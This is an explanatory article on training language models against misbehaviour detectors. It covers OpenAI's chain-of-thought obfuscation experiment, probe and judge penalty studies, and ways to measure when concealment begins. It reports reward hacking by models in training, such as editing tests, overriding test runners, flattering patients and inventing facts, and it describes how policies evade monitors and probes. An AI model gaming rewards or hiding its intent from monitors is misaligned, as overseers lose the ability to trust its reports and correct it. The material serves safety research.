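# How to use misbehaviour detectors in AI training without making them useless

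## How training on a detector can ruin it

A misbehaviour detector is any tool that scores a language model's output, reasoning or internal activity for signs of cheating, lying or other conduct the model's developer does not want. Developers use detectors on finished models and on models still in training. During training, they can also use the scores as feedback, so that the model learns to produce less of whatever triggers the detector. But misbehaviour is only correlated with what triggers the detector, so the model can learn to stop triggering it while still misbehaving. The developer is then left with a weaker detector and no sign that anything is wrong.

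### Reinforcement learning in brief

A language model first learns to predict text and is later trained with reinforcement learning. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, samples several answers to a task. A scoring rule gives each answer a number, called the reward. For a coding task, the reward might be 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. An optimiser then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, and the process repeats with the next batch of tasks.

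A common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), grades each answer against the others that the policy gave to the same task. Each answer i, with reward r_i, gets an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

The optimiser raises or lowers the probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a task and four pass. Each passing answer gets an advantage of +1 and each failing one gets −1. If only one passes, it gets about +2.65 and the other seven get −0.38 each. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the task in that step.

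Developers often add a KL penalty, a cost for moving the policy's output distribution away from that of the starting model (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are). The training then maximises average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets how tight the leash is. In the ideal case this has a known solution:

new probability of an answer ∝ starting probability × exp(reward / β)

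Suppose one kind of answer starts out ten thousand times rarer than an honest failure but gets a reward of 1, while the failure gets 0. With β = 0.1, the exponential factor is about 22,000, so the rare kind ends up about twice as common as the failure. With β = 0.5, the factor is about 7, so the rare kind is still more than a thousand times rarer than the failure.

Nothing in this loop checks how an answer earned its score. This leads to reward hacking, where the policy gets high reward through a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, for instance by changing the tests that its program was supposed to pass. Detectors are meant to catch this, and two types are common. An LLM judge is a second language model that reads the policy's text and rates how suspicious it is. That text often includes the chain of thought, the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. A probe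 is a small classifier that works on the policy's activations, the numbers that its layers compute while it processes text. The simplest kind multiplies the activations by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score for, say, deception.

### Two ways to satisfy a penalty

Suppose an alarm from the detector cancels the reward. An honest success still earns 1 and an honest failure earns 0. Open cheating passes the tests but trips the detector, so it also earns 0. Concealed cheating passes the tests without tripping the detector, so it earns 1.

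The new rule gives honest successes and concealed cheats the same reward. By the formula above, answers with equal rewards keep their starting proportions, so the penalty removes open cheating and leaves the ratio of honest successes to concealed cheats unchanged. This works very well on a task that the policy solves honestly 300 times in 1,000 and cheats on undetectably once in 1,000, because honest successes still outnumber concealed cheats 300 to 1. A task beyond the policy's ability has no honest successes, so if one of eight attempts is a concealed cheat, it is the only success and receives the full +2.65. The optimiser adjusts one set of weights for all tasks, so concealed cheating learned on hard tasks can spread to easy ones.

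A policy can learn to evade a detector without planning anything or knowing that the detector exists. Training reinforces whatever scored well, including misbehaviour that the detector missed. The policy's text may drift towards cases that the detector misjudged from the start, or its activations may shift until a probe misclassifies them.

Whether the model learns honesty or concealment depends on which is easier to learn. An easy task makes honesty easier. Concealment is easy when the model can misbehave just as well without producing the evidence, as when it announces a simple hack in its reasoning but doesn't need to. A hack that takes a page of explicit planning is harder to hide. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues, who turn part of this into a rule for predicting trouble before a run starts. They split the reward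 into a term for the final output and a term for the chain of thought, and classify the pair as aligned, orthogonal or in conflict. In their experiments, training with terms in conflict made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. For example, a reward for passing tests conflicts with a penalty for reasoning about how to cheat them wherever cheating is the easiest way to pass.

### OpenAI's experiment

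The standard demonstration comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025). The paper reports two separate pieces of work at OpenAI, which readers often treat as one.

In the first, they monitored a frontier reasoning model while it trained on coding tasks. The detector was GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, prompted to look for answers that got around the tests. Two hacks had spread to nearly every training environment, and both were simple enough to find afterwards by searching for a string of code, which gave the researchers a ground truth. A detector that read the model's reasoning as well as its actions and outputs flagged 95% of the bad samples (its recall). One that read only actions and outputs flagged 60%, and just 40% for one of the two hacks. The researchers used the flags to find and patch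 the bugs that made the hacks possible, and did not penalise the model for being flagged.

That gap between 95% and 60% is what a developer stands to lose if the reasoning stops being informative.

The second study put the detector into the reward and used a smaller, non-frontier model as the policy. The policy received a small codebase in which some tests failed, and earned its reward by making every test pass. The researchers left the tests and the testing framework editable, but instructed the policy not to change them. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed every test as submitted but failed at least one after they reverted the policy's changes to the tests. This count misses other ways of cheating, such as writing the expected values straight into the program, but on inspection, editing the tests was the hack the policy learned most easily.

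Without any penalty, the policy learned to edit the tests and did so more often as training went on. Its reasoning also became more explicit about the cheating, so GPT-4o, this time reading only the chain of thought, had higher recall later in the run even though nobody had updated it. By the halfway point, it flagged almost every cheating answer.

Baker and colleagues then changed the reward so that an answer had to pass the tests without the detector flagging it. Throughout training, this policy produced more honest solutions than the first one and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the detector's recall on that cheating fell to near zero. In a typical example from late in the run, the chain of thought contains a few sensible fixes and some files worth checking. The policy then edits a test so that it passes trivially.

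So the penalty lowered the true rate of misbehaviour but also ruined the detector used to measure it. OpenAI's public announcement, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), leads with the second effect, saying that penalising "bad thoughts" does not stop most of the misbehaviour and makes models hide their intent. This is a fair warning, but someone who read only the announcement could miss that the penalised model misbehaved less than the unpenalised one.

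The effect of timing is clearest when the detector is used as a filter. The researchers took both policies at various stages of training and drew new samples until one passed the detector, up to 32 tries. Early in training, the penalised policy produced more genuine solutions than the unpenalised one and no more cheating. About a quarter of the way through, the share of accepted answers that were cheats began to climb quickly for the penalised policy but stayed low for the unpenalised one. By the middle of training, the unpenalised policy often failed to produce an answer that passed in 32 tries, because it cheated so much and its output made this explicit each time. A developer would much rather have that failure, since it is impossible to overlook.

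Baker and colleagues point out that stopping at the quarter mark would have kept the gain and avoided most of the damage. They could identify that point only because they had built a task with a known hack and an independent way to count how often the policy used it. In an ordinary run nobody has that count, and the detector can't distinguish a policy that has stopped cheating from one that has learned to hide it. OpenAI therefore recommended against strong direct pressure on the reasoning of frontier models until someone finds a way to apply it without this effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) quotes this recommendation with approval.

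### The detector that could not see the actions

Josh Levy raised the best-known objection in a comment on the paper, and *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* relays it. The detector in the penalty experiment read only the reasoning, so the policy could openly edit a test without penalty as long as the preceding text sounded innocent. Levy argues that this made concealment the easiest option. If the detector had also read the actions, the policy would have had to disguise both, and solving the problem might have been easier.

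Baker and colleagues largely concede the point. They hid the actions from the detector on purpose, to isolate the effect of pressure on the reasoning, and they say that hacks this simple could survive only because of that choice. In this task, an edited test file is obvious evidence of a hack. The experiment shows that concealment can arise under ordinary training pressure, but it is poor evidence for how often concealment would arise with a detector that reads everything. A detector used in training should be able to see where the misbehaviour happens.

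The objection has limits, though. The frontier run, where nobody had planted the hack, suggests that actions alone reveal about 60% of hacks. If training pressure removes the evidence from the reasoning, a detector that reads both reasoning and actions would catch roughly what an action-only detector would. Whether the pressure would have that effect in the frontier run is an open question. Complicated hacks may require the model to write out its working, which would make them harder to conceal, but Baker and colleagues expect that protection to weaken as models become able to do more without writing it down.

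The reward rule also encouraged cheating, regardless of the detector's input. Detected cheating and honest failure both earned zero, so on a task the policy could not solve, it lost no reward by trying to cheat, even if the detector caught nine in ten attempts. Scoring detected cheating below honest failure would have given the policy a reason to stop trying to cheat, but the experiment does not show what would have happened under that rule.

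### Degrees of use

"Training on a detector" covers several practices that put very different amounts of pressure on the policy. At one end, the developer has no detector or ignores the one they have. Ignoring a detector keeps it intact but does nothing about the misbehaviour.

The next option is to monitor a model's reasoning without letting the results affect its reward. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes monitoring of the reasoning as one layer of defence, alongside safety training, behavioural testing and code review. The claim that models struggle to control their reasoning offers some reassurance to anyone who relies on this monitoring, but it concerns only what models can do now. Reinforcement learning could still change a model's reasoning even if the model can't control it, as the penalty experiment did.

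A developer can also test the finished model with the detector, and discard the model if it fails. A toy case by Matt MacDermott, summarised in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, shows why this differs in kind from penalising the model during training. Suppose that 90% of the training methods on a developer's list yield a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those the developer intended. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a model trained against the test can easily learn to get around it. If the developer puts the test into the training objective, nearly every model passes, so passing is no evidence of alignment and the chance that the model is aligned stays at 10%. If the developer trains without the test and discards the models that fail, 9% of all models are aligned and pass, and another 9% are misaligned and pass, so a model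 that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. However, only 18% of runs produce a model that passes, or about one in every five or six. The calculation also assumes that the developer draws each new method from the list without adjusting it to the test. A team that keeps adjusting its method after each failure until a model passes is also optimising against the test, though more slowly.

Repairing the environment, as OpenAI did in its frontier run, is somewhat like training on the detector. The team patched the bugs that the detector exposed and left the ones it missed, so hacks that the policy never mentioned in its reasoning were slightly more likely to survive. Baker and colleagues describe this as a very small evolutionary pressure and had found no evidence that it caused harm.

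The developer can also use the detector's verdict in the training update itself, by leaving flagged samples out or subtracting a penalty from the reward. With a probe, the developer can go further and add its score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, then differentiate through it. Neel Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) lists this stronger option separately. It gives the optimiser the direction in which to move each activation to lower the score, whereas a penalty in the reward shows only that one answer scored better than another. Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, finds the reward version less worrying for that reason, but says he does not know how much harder it makes the probe to break. A commenter on his post guessed that the reward version is more worrying, because differentiating through one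 probe would probably defeat only that probe, while reinforcement learning might produce concealment that also works against others.

### Whether to do it at all

The argument against training on detectors predates the OpenAI result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes a 2022 line by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI alignment: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." He claims that such training partly produces more aligned thoughts and partly produces unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, turned this into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique*. Under his rule, a developer may train on the model's final output, but never on how the model reached it or on any technique for analysing that process. The developer relies on the technique to find out that something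 has gone wrong, and training on it makes it useless where it matters most.

This rule is simple to follow and audit, which matters a lot in a company under commercial pressure. Its weak point is its distinction between output and method. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, rejects that distinction and draws a stricter conclusion. In his view, training on human ratings of outputs already rewards bad behaviour that looks good, and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

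Nanda also rejects the line between behaviour and internals, but he draws the opposite conclusion. All training optimises some stand-in for what the developer wants, and he sees no principled reason to allow training on behaviour but not on internals. Some properties may be much easier to specify using internals, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had worked out that someone was testing it. He also argues that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, generally finds the solution that is easiest to learn. If the policy can score well on a task only by breaking the detector, the detector has to be very robust. If the policy could instead learn the desired behaviour with little extra difficulty, the detector only has to be harder to break than that behaviour is to learn, which is a much weaker requirement. Nanda limits his conclusion to research. He does not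 know whether these methods would be good for frontier training, and he worries most about variants that keep retraining the probe during the run.

Bronson Schoen, an outside reviewer of the OpenAI paper, replied that developers need a held-out detector, one whose verdicts never influence training, and that the line between behaviour and internals is not what matters. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on reasoning can still check the internals. After training on the internals, there is nothing further to check. If the probe then flags nothing, the model may be behaving well or may have learned to disguise its activations. Schoen also expects companies to presume that a useful technique is safe until somebody proves that it causes concealment, and he thinks the burden of proof should be reversed.

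Nanda replied that "internals" is a broad category, so if training breaks a simple probe, a more complex probe or one for a different concept may still work. He added that the field has no lie detector he trusts, so the prohibition may not yet protect much of value. This second argument applies far better to probes than to chains of thought, because monitoring chains of thought already catches hacks in real training runs. A developer could reasonably accept the argument for probes and reject it for chains of thought.

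*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* goes further than Nanda and tentatively recommends that developers train on some detectors, perhaps many. It argues that the standard methods for making models helpful and harmless already rely on imperfect judges and have worked moderately well. It warns that the plain penalty is likely to teach misbehaviour that is hard to detect, and recommends instead having a judge describe what went wrong, drawing a general principle from the description, and training the model on that principle. The paper recommends trying to train out reward hacking and careless work, but not scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the developer does not share. It says a developer who catches a model scheming should probably not deploy it at all.

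In the comments on that post, the author and Schoen disagree about how much a developer should give up to keep a held-out detector. The author thinks having one is desirable but would accept audit signals that resemble the training signals if that made training much more effective. Schoen would not, arguing that nobody can know whether the training produced good behaviour or concealment without an independent measurement. He says a developer who gives up that measurement should admit to being in an emergency.

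## Measuring when concealment begins

A held-out detector lets a developer check a finished model. To judge the training design, the developer also needs to know what happened during the run and what would have happened without the design. Much of this information is impossible to reconstruct later, so the developer has to plan how to collect it before training starts.

An experiment needs to measure whether concealed misbehaviour started later than it otherwise would have, whether there is less misbehaviour at the end of training, and whether the detector can still tell bad samples from good ones. A method often improves one of these without improving the others. In Baker and colleagues' experiment, the penalty lowered the rate of cheating but made the detector useless. Another design might delay cheating by 200 steps without changing the final rate, which helps only if the developer stops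 training before the cheating starts.

A detector can become less accurate even when the policy has nothing to conceal. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes a run in which a penalty based on a probe fully suppressed reward hacking. The researchers had set the probe's threshold low, so early in the run it flagged about 60% of the answers, all of them innocent. The policy could still gain reward by lowering the probe's scores on its honest answers, and by step 400 the probe flagged almost nothing. The probe had caught 89% of stored hacks from other runs before this run, but caught only 48% of them afterwards. Someone who read only the policy's answers would have missed this decline and judged the run a complete success.

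### Putting a date on it

Onset is the training step at which concealed misbehaviour first passes a stated threshold. The developer should fix the threshold in advance, since it is easy to pick a flattering one afterwards. If the policy produces 256 answers per step and the threshold is 5% of answers being both bad and unflagged, 13 such answers are enough to pass it. A single unlucky batch could contain that many, so it makes sense to average over about ten steps. A lower threshold gives an earlier warning but more false alarms.

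Wong and colleagues set a much higher bar, counting a policy as reward hacking only once its hacks outnumber its correct answers, whether or not the detector flags them. A policy that solved 35% of its problems and hacked another 20% would not count. The rule separates their hacking runs from the rest well enough, because they trained long enough for the hack to take over if the policy was going to learn it. But it only shows when hacking took over, which may be long after the first concealed cheat.

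Runs that never reach onset have no onset step to average, and leaving them out can make a better design look worse. Suppose that without a detector, all ten runs start hacking, five at step 100 and five at step 300. A new design prevents the five late cases and does nothing for the early ones. Average onset among the runs that hacked falls from step 200 to step 100, even though half as many runs hacked. A developer can avoid this problem by plotting the share of all runs that have not yet started hacking at each step.

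Published studies mostly report how many runs went bad or how much misbehaviour remained at the end, and rarely when it began. In the coding experiments of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, by Wong and colleagues, the main measure is the share of runs that hacked. A run counts the same whether hacking took over at step 60 or step 390. An earlier version of the abstract reported that hacking rates across seeds fell "from 70-100% to 0%", while the later version says only that some interventions returned the rates to their level before training. Neither result shows whether the remaining failures began later in training.

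A low hacking rate after a fixed number of steps might also mean that hacking has only been delayed until after the experiment ends. Training for longer can check this. Wong and colleagues did so for their runs on easier problems, where models hacked less often and later, and found almost the same hacking rates at step 800 as at step 400. They did not have the budget to extend the other runs.

### Evasion and degradation

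A detector may start missing more hacks because of evasion or degradation. In evasion, bad samples score as less suspicious than before. In degradation, the detector loses its ability to tell bad samples from good ones. The difference matters because a developer can often fix evasion by moving the threshold.

To measure degradation, compare the scores on bad samples with the scores on good ones:

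d′ = (mean score of bad samples − mean score of good samples) / standard deviation

The formula assumes both groups have about the same spread. If they don't, people commonly use the square root of the average of the two variances. A d′ of 0 means the average bad sample looks exactly as suspicious as the average good one.

The other common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, the share of good samples wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen bad sample scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the gap between a random bad score and a random good one averages d′ standard deviations. Its own standard deviation is √2 times as large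 as that of a single score, because the variances add. Therefore

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A d′ of 1 gives an AUROC of 0.76, and a d′ of 3 gives 0.98. LLM judges often return whole numbers that pile up on a few values, so for them it is safer to compute AUROC directly by comparing pairs of samples.

Suppose a detector's scores for good and bad samples each have a standard deviation of 10. Before training, good samples average 40 and bad ones 70. The developer sets the threshold at 56.5, which flags 5% of good samples and 91% of bad ones. The table shows this starting point and three ways the scores might look after training.

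| | Good mean | Bad mean | d′ | AUROC | Recall at old threshold | False positives at 91% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 | 70 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 91% | 5% |
| All scores fall | 15 | 45 | 3.0 | 0.98 | 13% | 5% |
| Only bad scores fall | 40 | 45 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 13% | 80% |
| Only good scores rise | 65 | 70 | 0.5 | 0.64 | 91% | 80% |

When all scores fall by 25 points, recall at the old threshold drops to 13%, but lowering the threshold to about 31.5 fixes the problem. When only the bad samples' scores fall, recall at the old threshold is also 13%, but a new threshold doesn't help, because catching 91% of the bad samples again would mean flagging 80% of the good ones. Recall alone can't distinguish these two cases, nor does it reveal the last one, where the detector catches as many bad samples as before but flags many more good ones.

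But to find the new threshold, the developer needs samples from the trained policy that are known to be good, and can't use the detector to identify them.

### Three tasks with known loopholes

Wong and colleagues built tasks in which they could tell independently whether the policy had cheated. The policy was Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. It answered without a chain of thought, so every detector used either the answer or the activations behind it. They trained the policy with GRPO on 16 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001, which constrained the policy very little. They did not prompt the policy to cheat or fine-tune it on examples of cheating.

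The coding task used 992 medium or hard LeetCode problems, and the policy could solve about 20% of them at the start. An answer earned 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for compiling. The loophole let the policy replace the function that ran the tests with its own version. The researchers ran the real tests separately, which gave them an exact label for every answer.

In the medical task, the policy answered patients' questions. Each question was followed by a leading question that suggested a diagnosis, and the suggested diagnosis was wrong half the time. The policy received a reward of 1.0 for matching a physician's reference answer and 0.5 for an incorrect answer that agreed with the patient, so it could learn to flatter patients.

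The third task was to write a one-paragraph biography of a famous person. The reward combined the number of factual claims, the share of them that a Wikipedia extract supported, and a quality rating. Doubling the weight on the number of claims created the loophole. Without a detector, the policy learned to fill its biographies with invented dates and names. Its detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while its correctness score fell from 0.23 to 0.11.

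The labels are weaker in these last two tasks because they depend on language models. In blind checks, human raters agreed with 96% of the labels on 50 medical answers and with 88.5% of the fact-checking labels across 25 biographies. Qwen3 235B, which was also the standard LLM judge, produced the medical labels. Labelling was much easier than detection because the labelling model was given the physician's answer, but it and the detector could still make some of the same mistakes.

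Training lasted 400 steps for the coding and medical tasks and 200 for the biographies, where hacking appeared sooner. Every experiment ran ten times with different random seeds, which mainly changed the order of the training problems.

The researchers trained the coding probe on examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance that were unrelated to the coding problems. The probe took the current policy's activations at layer 22 of 36 as input. The LLM judge rated each answer from 0 to 10 for signs of reward hacking, using a prompt that described how the scoring worked but did not mention the loophole.

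On coding answers collected before the monitored runs, the probe had an AUROC of 0.84, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.4. The researchers set its thresholds on other data, aiming for false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. On the coding answers, the actual rates were 0.8%, 9.6% and 40%, and recall was 13%, 51% and 88%. A threshold set on one kind of data can therefore produce far more false positives on another. Because recall and false-positive rates vary so much with the threshold, a paper that reports only AUROC leaves out much of what a developer needs.

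### What the plain penalties did

The simplest design subtracted 3.0 from the reward for a coding answer whenever the detector fired, which cancelled the reward for passing the tests. The standard probe had its threshold set for 5% false positives, and the judge used Qwen3 235B. With either detector, most runs still learned to hack. The researchers then closed the loophole and tested how well the policies could code without it. Those trained with the judge did slightly better than the original model but far worse than policies trained without a loophole. Those trained with the probe did slightly worse than the original.

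The detectors were weak from the start, so these failures don't prove that the policy learned to evade them. An undetected hack earned a reward of 3.5 and a flagged one earned 0.5, so at the probe's initial recall of 51%, the average hack was worth about 1.97. Wong and colleagues put the share of problems solved at around 35% when hacking breaks out. If every answer compiles and 9.6% of honest answers trigger a false alarm, an honest attempt is worth about 1.26. Hacking therefore earned a higher average reward than honest attempts even against an unchanged probe. Against the judge, with 67% recall and 3.5% false positives, the two were worth about the same.

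But learned evasion seems to have made things worse. The researchers also simulated detectors by flipping some of the true labels at random, which left the policy no pattern to exploit. A simulated detector with 70% accuracy, lower than either real detector's, suppressed hacking at least as well as the real ones.

To see how the policy got past the probe, the researchers separated semantic evasion, where the text moves to cases the probe already misjudged, from representation evasion, where the activations shift. To detect semantic evasion, they ran the trained policy's answers through the original model and applied the probe there. They tracked representation evasion with representation drift:

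drift = probe score on the trained model's activations − probe score on the original model's activations, for the same text

Suppose the probe flags scores above 0.48. At step 100, a hack scores 0.40 on both the original model and the trained one. The drift is zero, and the probe misses the hack because of how the text is written, which is semantic evasion. At step 300, another hack scores 0.60 on the original model and 0.30 on the trained one. The drift is −0.30, and the probe misses a hack it would have caught on the original activations, which is representation evasion. The numbers in this example are invented, but every run with the probe penalty followed the same order. The policy first learned to hack through semantic evasion, and representation evasion came only after hacking was already the dominant behaviour. The average drift in these runs reached −0.24.

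A developer who checked only the final model would find drift and might well blame it for the probe's failure. The developer might then try to protect the probe against shifting activations, for instance by always running it on a copy of the original model, but the probe would have missed the early hacks there too. To learn whether the drift or the missed hacks came first, the developer has to save the policy or its scores at regular intervals and keep the original model for comparison.

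The activations moved even though the probe was used only for a penalty in the reward, which Nanda considers less worrying than differentiating through the probe. The shift was largest at layer 22, where the probe was, smaller at layer 18 and absent at layer 9, which suggests that the penalty caused it. But the researchers had chosen layer 22 because the probe worked best there. If the policy simply came to represent hacking differently, the change would also be easiest to see at that layer.

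### Control runs

To settle that question, the developer needs a control run with the same task and loophole but no detector in the reward. The developer still runs the detector on the control run's answers and records the scores, but doesn't use them in training.

Probe readings can shift even without a penalty, because training on successful hacks changes the weights, and with them the activations for a given text. If drift reaches −0.25 with a penalty and −0.15 without one, the penalty can't be responsible for all of it. This comparison is a little rough, because a policy without a penalty usually hacks more and so trains on more hacks. Measuring drift on one fixed set of texts removes some of the difference. A detector can also improve during a run without a penalty, as GPT-4o did when OpenAI's unpenalised policy became more explicit about its cheating.

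The control run also helps to identify what changed in the text. Wong and colleagues looked for features of hacked code that went with mistakes by the LLM judge. The judge was less accurate on code with a larger share of comments (a correlation of −0.12). But comments made up 33% of the code in hacks from the control runs and only 26% in hacks from the penalised ones, which suggests that the policy had not learned to fool the judge with comments. Explanations after the code were more common in penalised hacks, appearing in 29% of them and 5% of control hacks. Their correlation with the judge's accuracy was only −0.03, so they account for very little of its failure.

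A second baseline is a run with the loophole closed, which shows how much the policy can learn without exploiting it. Without this baseline, a design that suppresses hacking only by stopping the policy from learning could look like a success. Wong and colleagues rightly counted as failures a few runs in which the policy collapsed into worthless answers that the detector didn't flag. A developer should also record every held-out detector's scores in every run, since training on one detector can weaken others.

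### Labels and seeds

All of these measures depend on knowing which samples are bad. Nobody has a complete set of labels in a production run, so the developer has to plant some tasks with a known loophole and an independent check, or have people read a random sample of the answers that the detector passed. The sample must be fairly large, because even if reviewers find no misbehaviour in 300 unflagged answers, the true rate among unflagged answers could still be about 1%. This also assumes that the reviewers miss nothing, which is optimistic when training has favoured answers that look innocent.

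The same arithmetic applies to whole runs. If a design fails in a fraction p of runs, the chance that ten runs are all clean is (1 − p)^10. This equals 5% when p is about 0.26, so ten clean runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, as a one-sided 95% bound. With three clean runs the bound is 63%, and it takes 59 clean runs to bring it down to 5%.

Small differences between designs are just as hard to establish. If one design fails in 10 of 10 runs and another in 6 of 10, Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of 0.09, even though the difference looks large. With the same number of runs, recording when concealment begins can provide more information than recording only whether it does.

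Solving this problem takes more runs, because extra samples within a run all come from one policy with one history. A 400-step run in this set-up produces 102,400 answers, but if the policy happens to learn the hack early, thousands of them will be hacks. Wong and colleagues caution that the p-values in their analysis of the judge's errors are only approximate for this reason. Each of their runs took 8 to 12 hours on one H200, a high-end Nvidia chip, so 59 runs would take roughly 470 to 710 hours. That is feasible for a model with four billion parameters, but nobody will repeat a frontier training run 59 times. Developers will have to get their seed counts from smaller models and argue that the result carries over.

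## Choosing which detectors to train on and which to keep for auditing

A developer with several detectors can train on some of them and keep the others to audit the result. Each detector used in training becomes less useful as a check. The detectors kept for auditing may get worse too, because a policy that learns to evade one detector can also learn to evade others.

### The value of an untouched test

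In Matt MacDermott's toy case from *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, a model that passes an untouched test has a 50% chance of being aligned, against 10% if the developer trained on the test. Bayes' rule shows how the figure changes when a test is only partly spoiled:

odds after passing = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass / share of misaligned models that pass)

The test kept out of training passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, a ratio of 9. If the odds that a model is aligned start at 1 to 9, a pass makes them even. If every model learns to evade the test, the ratio is 1 and a pass doesn't change the odds.

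MacDermott compares this to trying to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. A donor who stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence will probably find a French speaker, but one who advertises the sentence and the prize on a poster may find someone who looked up the translation.

The 50% figure depends heavily on the inputs, as MacDermott concedes. If 1% of the methods work and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, passing raises the probability that a model is aligned from 1% to 2%.

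The calculation also assumes that each method works or fails independently of the others. Methods from one team share assumptions, so perhaps many of them work or almost none do. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every method on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. A model that passes at the first attempt still has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the first model fails and the second passes, the chance is 10%, and if the first pass comes at the third attempt, it is about 1%. Each failure makes a later pass weaker evidence of alignment, so a developer should keep a record of failed models.

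Now suppose the developer trains on a different detector and saves this test for the audit, but the training also helps misaligned models pass it. If 40% of misaligned models pass instead of 10%, the ratio falls from 9 to 2.25, and a model that passes has only a 20% chance of being aligned. The overall pass rate rises from 18% to 45%, which the developer may mistake for progress.

It could be real progress, since training on the other detector may also produce more aligned models. The last row of the table shows how large that improvement would have to be to make up for the damage to the test.

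| | Aligned before the test | Misaligned models that pass | All models that pass | Aligned among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test untouched | 10% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| Test fully evaded | 10% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Test weakened | 10% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Test weakened, training helps | 31% | 40% | 55% | 50% |

If the share of aligned models triples, a pass is as strong evidence of alignment as it was with the untouched test, and the developer needs about a third as many runs to get one. So training on a detector can be worthwhile even when it damages the audit. But to know whether it is, the developer needs to know roughly how much it damages the audit and how much it raises the share of aligned models. Researchers have begun to measure the damage, but nobody has measured what share of real models are aligned.

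### Judges the policy never trained against

Two detectors may make different mistakes, so that one catches what the other misses. A developer can check this before the training run by testing both on stored samples. That test doesn't show whether one detector will stay accurate while the policy trains on the other, and finding that out takes a training run.

Wong and colleagues looked at this in their coding task. In the runs where Qwen3 235B supplied the penalty, they also scored the answers with three other LLM judges. All four judges had performed about equally well on stored answers from before training. In the first three of these runs, the accuracy of Qwen3 235B fell by 43%, while that of the unused judges fell by 34% (DeepSeek V4 Flash), 33% (Kimi K2.5) and 30% (GLM 5.1).

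The judges not used in training therefore lost at least two-thirds as much as the one the policy trained against, although they came from three different companies. These estimates are rough because there were only three runs, and the 95% interval for GLM 5.1 is 12% to 48%. Wong and colleagues add that stronger judges or better prompts might have remained reliable. Still, a developer who trains on one LLM judge and audits with another that reads the same text should expect the audit to be less reliable.

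### Training on probes and auditing with judges, or the reverse

A probe and an LLM judge seem less likely to fail together. Researchers tested this in 2026 with six detectors by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, on short programming problems. The score depended only on whether the policy's program passed a test the policy could see, so the policy could write the expected result into the code instead of solving the problem. Honest runs levelled off at about 60%, so cheating could still raise the score considerably.

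Four of the detectors were LLM judges. The strong judge, DeepSeek-chat, had an AUROC of 0.99 on example hacks, and the weak one, Claude Haiku 3, had 0.9. Each had two versions, one that read only the output and one that also read the chain of thought. The other two detectors were probes, one trained on honest and hacked solutions to these same problems and the other on examples of deception from elsewhere.

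In each run, one detector supplied a penalty:

reward = task score − λ × suspicion score

Both scores ran from 0 to 1. With λ = 1, a hack that the detector found maximally suspicious earned nothing, the same as an honest failure. With λ = 0.5, it still earned half a point, so a hack scored higher than an honest failure even when the detector caught it. A third schedule raised λ steadily from 0 to 1 during the run, which gave the policy time to discover the hack while the penalty was still small. The researchers used the two softer settings to encourage hacking, because they could learn little about how detectors fail from a policy that stayed honest. They also trained control runs without a penalty.

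The strong judge was very hard to fool, and the policy started hacking against it only when the penalty was very low. Training on it also made most of the other detectors better at separating hacks from honest answers. The weak judge was easier to fool. When the policy learned to get past one version of it, the other version usually rated the hacks as less suspicious too, and both probes became worse at separating hacks from honest answers.

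Training on a probe made all four LLM judges much worse at separating hacks from honest answers, and perhaps degraded them even more than it did the other probe. The uncertainty is wide. This was the most surprising effect, and the researchers had no explanation for it. They could not have predicted beforehand whether training on a probe would help or harm the judges.

These comparisons subtract the change in the control runs. Most detectors got slightly worse in those runs too, probably because the policy's answers changed as it hacked more.

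The unused detectors were more prone to evasion than to degradation. Their suspicion scores for hacks fell, but often stayed higher than their scores for honest answers. If this finding holds up, a developer could make many audits effective again by choosing a new threshold after training.

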